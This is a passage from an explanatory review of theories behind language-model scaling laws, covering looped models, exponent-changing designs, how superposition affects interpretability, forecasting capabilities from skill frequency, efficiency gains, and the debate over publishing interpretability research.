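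The theory is harder to apply to looped models, which run the same layers repeatedly. The 1/l law depends on layers making independent errors that partly cancel, but a repeated layer may make similar errors each time, in which case looping would lower the loss less than adding new layers. But identical layers can also produce a smooth path, for which the depth exponent is about 3 instead of 1, so looping could change the exponent. Sun and colleagues predict that loops that lower the loss should also lower F. They note that repeated and separate layers can differ in value, so a test would have to match stored parameters, training data and compute.

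Liu has also sketched designs that should change the exponents:

| Change | Compute exponent | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 | 64 times |
| Layers build on each other instead of averaging | 1/5 | 32 times |
| Training no longer slowed by the softmax | 1/3 | 8 times |
| Both | 1/2 | 4 times |

Liu suggests making layers build on each other by letting easy tokens leave the network early, so that later layers specialise in harder ones. In the best case, the loss from limited depth would fall exponentially with the number of layers. Liu also suggests that a model could avoid the slow softmax by first choosing a group of likely tokens and then a token within the group, which would make each prediction less sharply peaked. Liu is less confident about this idea because the model would still search the whole vocabulary.

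These designs are hypothetical, but Liu and Gore see the fast learning of Chen and colleagues' compressed student network as preliminary evidence that other exponents are possible. It is not yet known whether a language model could learn that way.

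## What the explanations offer interpretability, forecasting and training efficiency

A theory of scaling laws could help interpretability researchers, who study how models compute their answers, work out how many parts to look for. It could also help companies and governments predict what larger models will be able to do, and help developers spend less on training.

### The network that a model simulates

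In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn of an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they do it. They say the gap may widen as models scale. How fast it widens depends on what larger models have that smaller ones lack.

In the January 2026 essay, Michaud approaches this question with an idea from research on superposition, that a real network can roughly simulate a much larger, sparse one. In this imagined network, every feature has its own neuron and every mechanism has its own connections, and nearly all of them are idle on any given token. Because so few are active at once, they can share the real network's limited dimensions and parameters. To understand the real network, researchers would have to recover the imagined one, and the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder is a partial attempt at listing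 its features.

Scaling up a model enlarges the network it simulates. If it mainly adds ever rarer mechanisms, as the simplest skills theory implies, the dictionaries have to grow with the model. Suppose that the frequency exponent a is 1.34, that ten times the parameters means ten times the mechanisms, and that one dictionary entry captures each mechanism:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
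| Mechanisms, and dictionary entries needed | 1 million | 10 million |
| How often the model uses its rarest mechanism | once in 390 million tokens | once in 8.5 billion tokens |
| Text needed to see that mechanism 100 times | 39 billion tokens | 850 billion tokens |

A standard sparse autoencoder compares each hidden vector with every dictionary entry, so the compute needed to build the dictionary grows about 220-fold, before counting the larger model's greater width. Training the larger model takes only about 100 times the compute if parameters and data grow equally, so in this example the compute for building the dictionary grows faster than the compute for training the model.

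The newest mechanisms are also the easiest to miss. A dictionary with one million entries would leave out 90% of the larger model's mechanisms, including all those the smaller model lacks. The larger model uses the omitted mechanisms for only about 0.4% of tokens, so leaving them out would barely raise the dictionary's average error. This could matter for safety if a harmful behaviour depends on mechanisms that a model uses only in unusual situations.

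The task is easier if scaling mainly adds mechanisms that models use often but find hard to learn. Under Minniti and colleagues' rule for learning times, a small model can lack a common skill because the skill is difficult. If the larger model uses such a skill on one token in 10,000, a million tokens contain about 100 examples, and a dictionary without the skill would have a noticeable error. The mechanism would then be fairly easy to find, but it might still be hard to understand, since a mechanism that is hard to learn may have many interacting steps.

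Nobody knows which kind of mechanism dominates. One could compare a small and a large model trained on the same text and measure how often the features found only in the large one are active. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) mentions tools for comparing the features of two models, though to study fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task). But such a comparison would undercount rare mechanisms, because dictionaries are most likely to miss them.

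### Reading features that overlap

The superposition theory is more informative about how cleanly researchers can read a feature once they know its direction. If E features are active with strength 1 in a model of width m, and squared overlaps average 1/m, the false signals in a simple readout have a typical size of √(E/m). With 100 active features, that is 0.16 at a width of 4,096 and 0.08 at a width of 16,384. Individual features should therefore get easier to read as models get wider, unless wider models also have more features active at once. With 400 active features, the false signals in the wider model would again have a typical size of 0.16.

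Researchers could also try to train models without superposition, but the theory suggests such models would have to be much larger. Giving each of 50,000 tokens its own dimension would require a model about 12 times as wide as one with 4,096 dimensions, with about 150 times as many parameters at the same depth. Abstract concepts would need more dimensions still. Liu and colleagues want to encourage superposition because it lowers the loss, so the smallest model that reaches a given loss may be among the harder ones to interpret. They also suggest that models with the same loss but different degrees of superposition might differ in reasoning ability or in how well they respond to reinforcement learning (training by reward).

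### Forecasting a skill from its frequency

Developers can already forecast the loss by extending a fitted curve. An explanation of the scaling law could let them forecast cases the curve doesn't cover. For example, Liu and Gore argue that developers who have measured the coefficient for training time can predict the loss curve under any learning-rate schedule by adding up the learning rates. But developers can't tell from a forecast of the loss which abilities a model will have.

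In principle, the skills theory could help here, because the frequency of the rarest skill that a model learns falls as N^(-a). If a skill with frequency f₀ first appears in models with N₀ parameters, a skill with frequency f should appear at

N = N₀ · (f₀ / f)^(1/a)

Suppose a known skill appears at one billion parameters and another is 100 times rarer. The rarer skill should appear at about 31 billion parameters if a = 1.34, and at about 70 billion if a = 1.083. If data is the limit instead, the rarer skill needs 100 times as many tokens, whatever the value of a.

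Even imprecise forecasts of this kind would be valuable. Sharkey and colleagues note that knowing when models will gain dangerous capabilities would give companies more time to prepare safeguards and governments more time to write rules.

The obstacle is measuring f for a skill that no model has learned. Gradient clusters and sparse autoencoders can't do this because they find only what a model already has. People could search the training text for places where the skill would help. Recognising those places is feasible for three-digit addition, but much harder for a skill like noticing that an argument rests on a hidden assumption. With a = 1.34, overestimating f tenfold would make the predicted model size about 5.6 times too small.

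Many capabilities that people worry about don't correspond to a single skill. Finding and exploiting a security flaw takes many steps, and a model might learn most of them long before it can complete the task. Sharkey and colleagues point out that interpretability research mostly examines predictions at a single step, while capabilities often span several. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning mainly strengthens existing mechanisms instead of creating new ones. A model that fails every test of a capability might therefore have nearly all of what it needs, and a little more training could bring the capability out.

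Even for a single skill, frequency wouldn't be enough to predict when a network learns it, because the skill's difficulty, its prerequisites and the random seed also matter. To test how much frequency explains, researchers could identify a skill in a large model, use that model to mark the tokens on which the skill matters, and predict from the frequency of those tokens which smaller models in the same family have the skill. This wouldn't forecast a new capability, but they could check the prediction immediately. If it failed, there would be little reason to trust the method for skills they haven't yet observed.

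### What would count as an efficiency gain

Before developers can use an explanation to reduce training costs, someone has to make a prediction from it, change how a model is trained based on that prediction, and measure a saving over a well-tuned baseline. The tuning matters because a weak baseline can make almost any change look good, as the later comparisons with nGPT showed.

None of the three main candidates meets this standard:

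- Weighting data by skill has not produced a reliable saving, since Skill-It barely beat equal weighting in the later comparison.
- The formula for model shape does make a prediction, but its coefficients come from models that already had roughly the recommended shape, and Liu and Gore report no saving from changing it.
- Unit-length constraints do speed up training, but nGPT appeared before the superposition explanation of scaling.

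Minniti and colleagues' experiment with number names came closer, because diagnosing the transformer's quanta led to better training. However, the experiment relied on quanta written by hand.

Even if Liu and colleagues are right that nGPT's constraints promote superposition, its speed-up is not a benefit of the theory, because developers would have had nGPT anyway. The same is true of model shapes that designers found by trial and error and that were explained only afterwards. A later explanation can still be useful if designers learn something new from it, such as which constraints they could drop without losing the benefit.

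Liu and Gore consider adjusting the learning rate, its schedule, the batch size and the optimiser to be among the most accessible ways to lower the data coefficient. They also suspect that the Pythia models have a high data coefficient partly because they were trained with a large, constant batch size. Testing this would require predicting how much a smaller batch lowers the coefficient, then training models with both batch sizes and their other settings tuned. But developers already tune all these settings by experiment, so the theory would help only if it led to better values, or to equally good ones with fewer trial runs.

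### Whether to publish findings that could speed up AI

A developer who can train a model more cheaply can also spend the same budget on a more powerful one. Greater efficiency is one aim of the researchers behind the superposition theory. Liu and colleagues hope their findings will improve performance with less computation and fewer parameters. Liu and Gore call the study of coefficients the key near-term direction for improving performance, and they also hope for more interpretable models. Sharkey and colleagues, including Michaud, list more efficient architectures and better training procedures among the possible benefits of interpretability.

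Some people concerned about AI safety consider this a reason for caution. Nate Soares (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well it may get dangerous*, supports interpretability research but urges researchers to keep findings private if they could significantly advance AI capabilities. Soares suggests that researchers in different organisations share such findings only with each other and promise not to use them to build more powerful systems. Soares thought the field was not close to such findings in 2023, but that if it ever succeeds enough to make a real difference to safety, it will find serious capability improvements first. Soares also considers it much more important to stop the open publication of work aimed directly at capabilities.

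In at least one case, interpretability research has influenced model design in the direction that Soares fears. The research, including the work on induction heads, informed a language-model architecture called Hungry Hungry Hippos. Unlike with nGPT, the finding came before the design. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* judges that this architecture will probably not become the state of the art or bring advanced AI much closer, but still concludes that researchers should not publish most good interpretability work and should share it in less risky ways.

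Others think the gains are too small to justify secrecy. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, a forum post that collects several researchers' opinions, says that most advances in AI have come from high-level insights and trial and error, and very few from detailed knowledge of networks' internals. One commenter argues that publishing helps interpretability more than capabilities because far more people already work on capabilities. The commenter also argues that researchers who aren't trying to improve training are unlikely to do so by accident, because many who are trying hard find it difficult. This second argument doesn't apply to the scaling theories, since some of the researchers developing them are looking for such improvements.

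Interpretability's small effect on capabilities so far is also weak evidence about its future effect. The post suggests that it may have contributed little because it is still too far behind the state of the art to be useful. According to the post, better tools will probably help make models safer and more powerful about equally. If that is right, the lack of capability gains is not entirely reassuring, because it would mean that the field hasn't done much for safety either. A commenter on Soares's post adds that trial and error becomes more expensive as models grow, which might lead developers to look to interpretability for ideas.

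Others reply that the understanding is worth it even if the gains are real. In the collected opinions, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda calls superposition one of the biggest open problems in the field and thinks that understanding it better is well worth the effect on capabilities. A commenter, 1a3orn, argues that interpretability tools improve mainly because many people use and modify them, so secrecy would slow their improvement. 1a3orn would rather have AI capabilities six months further ahead if everyone could easily look inside their models.

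The post recommends deciding case by case how widely to share research. Researchers would first show work with a high potential for capability gains to a few trusted people, and publish the rest widely. According to the post, a method for listing features in superposition is less likely to improve capabilities than a basic insight into transformers that lets researchers decode such features throughout the network.

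For the scaling theories, the case for withholding a finding depends largely on whether it changes a coefficient or an exponent, because only a better exponent gives a saving that keeps growing with scale. The case is therefore much stronger for a working design that improves the exponent than for another measurement of overlap. Liu has already published the ideas for such designs, so only a working version could still be withheld.
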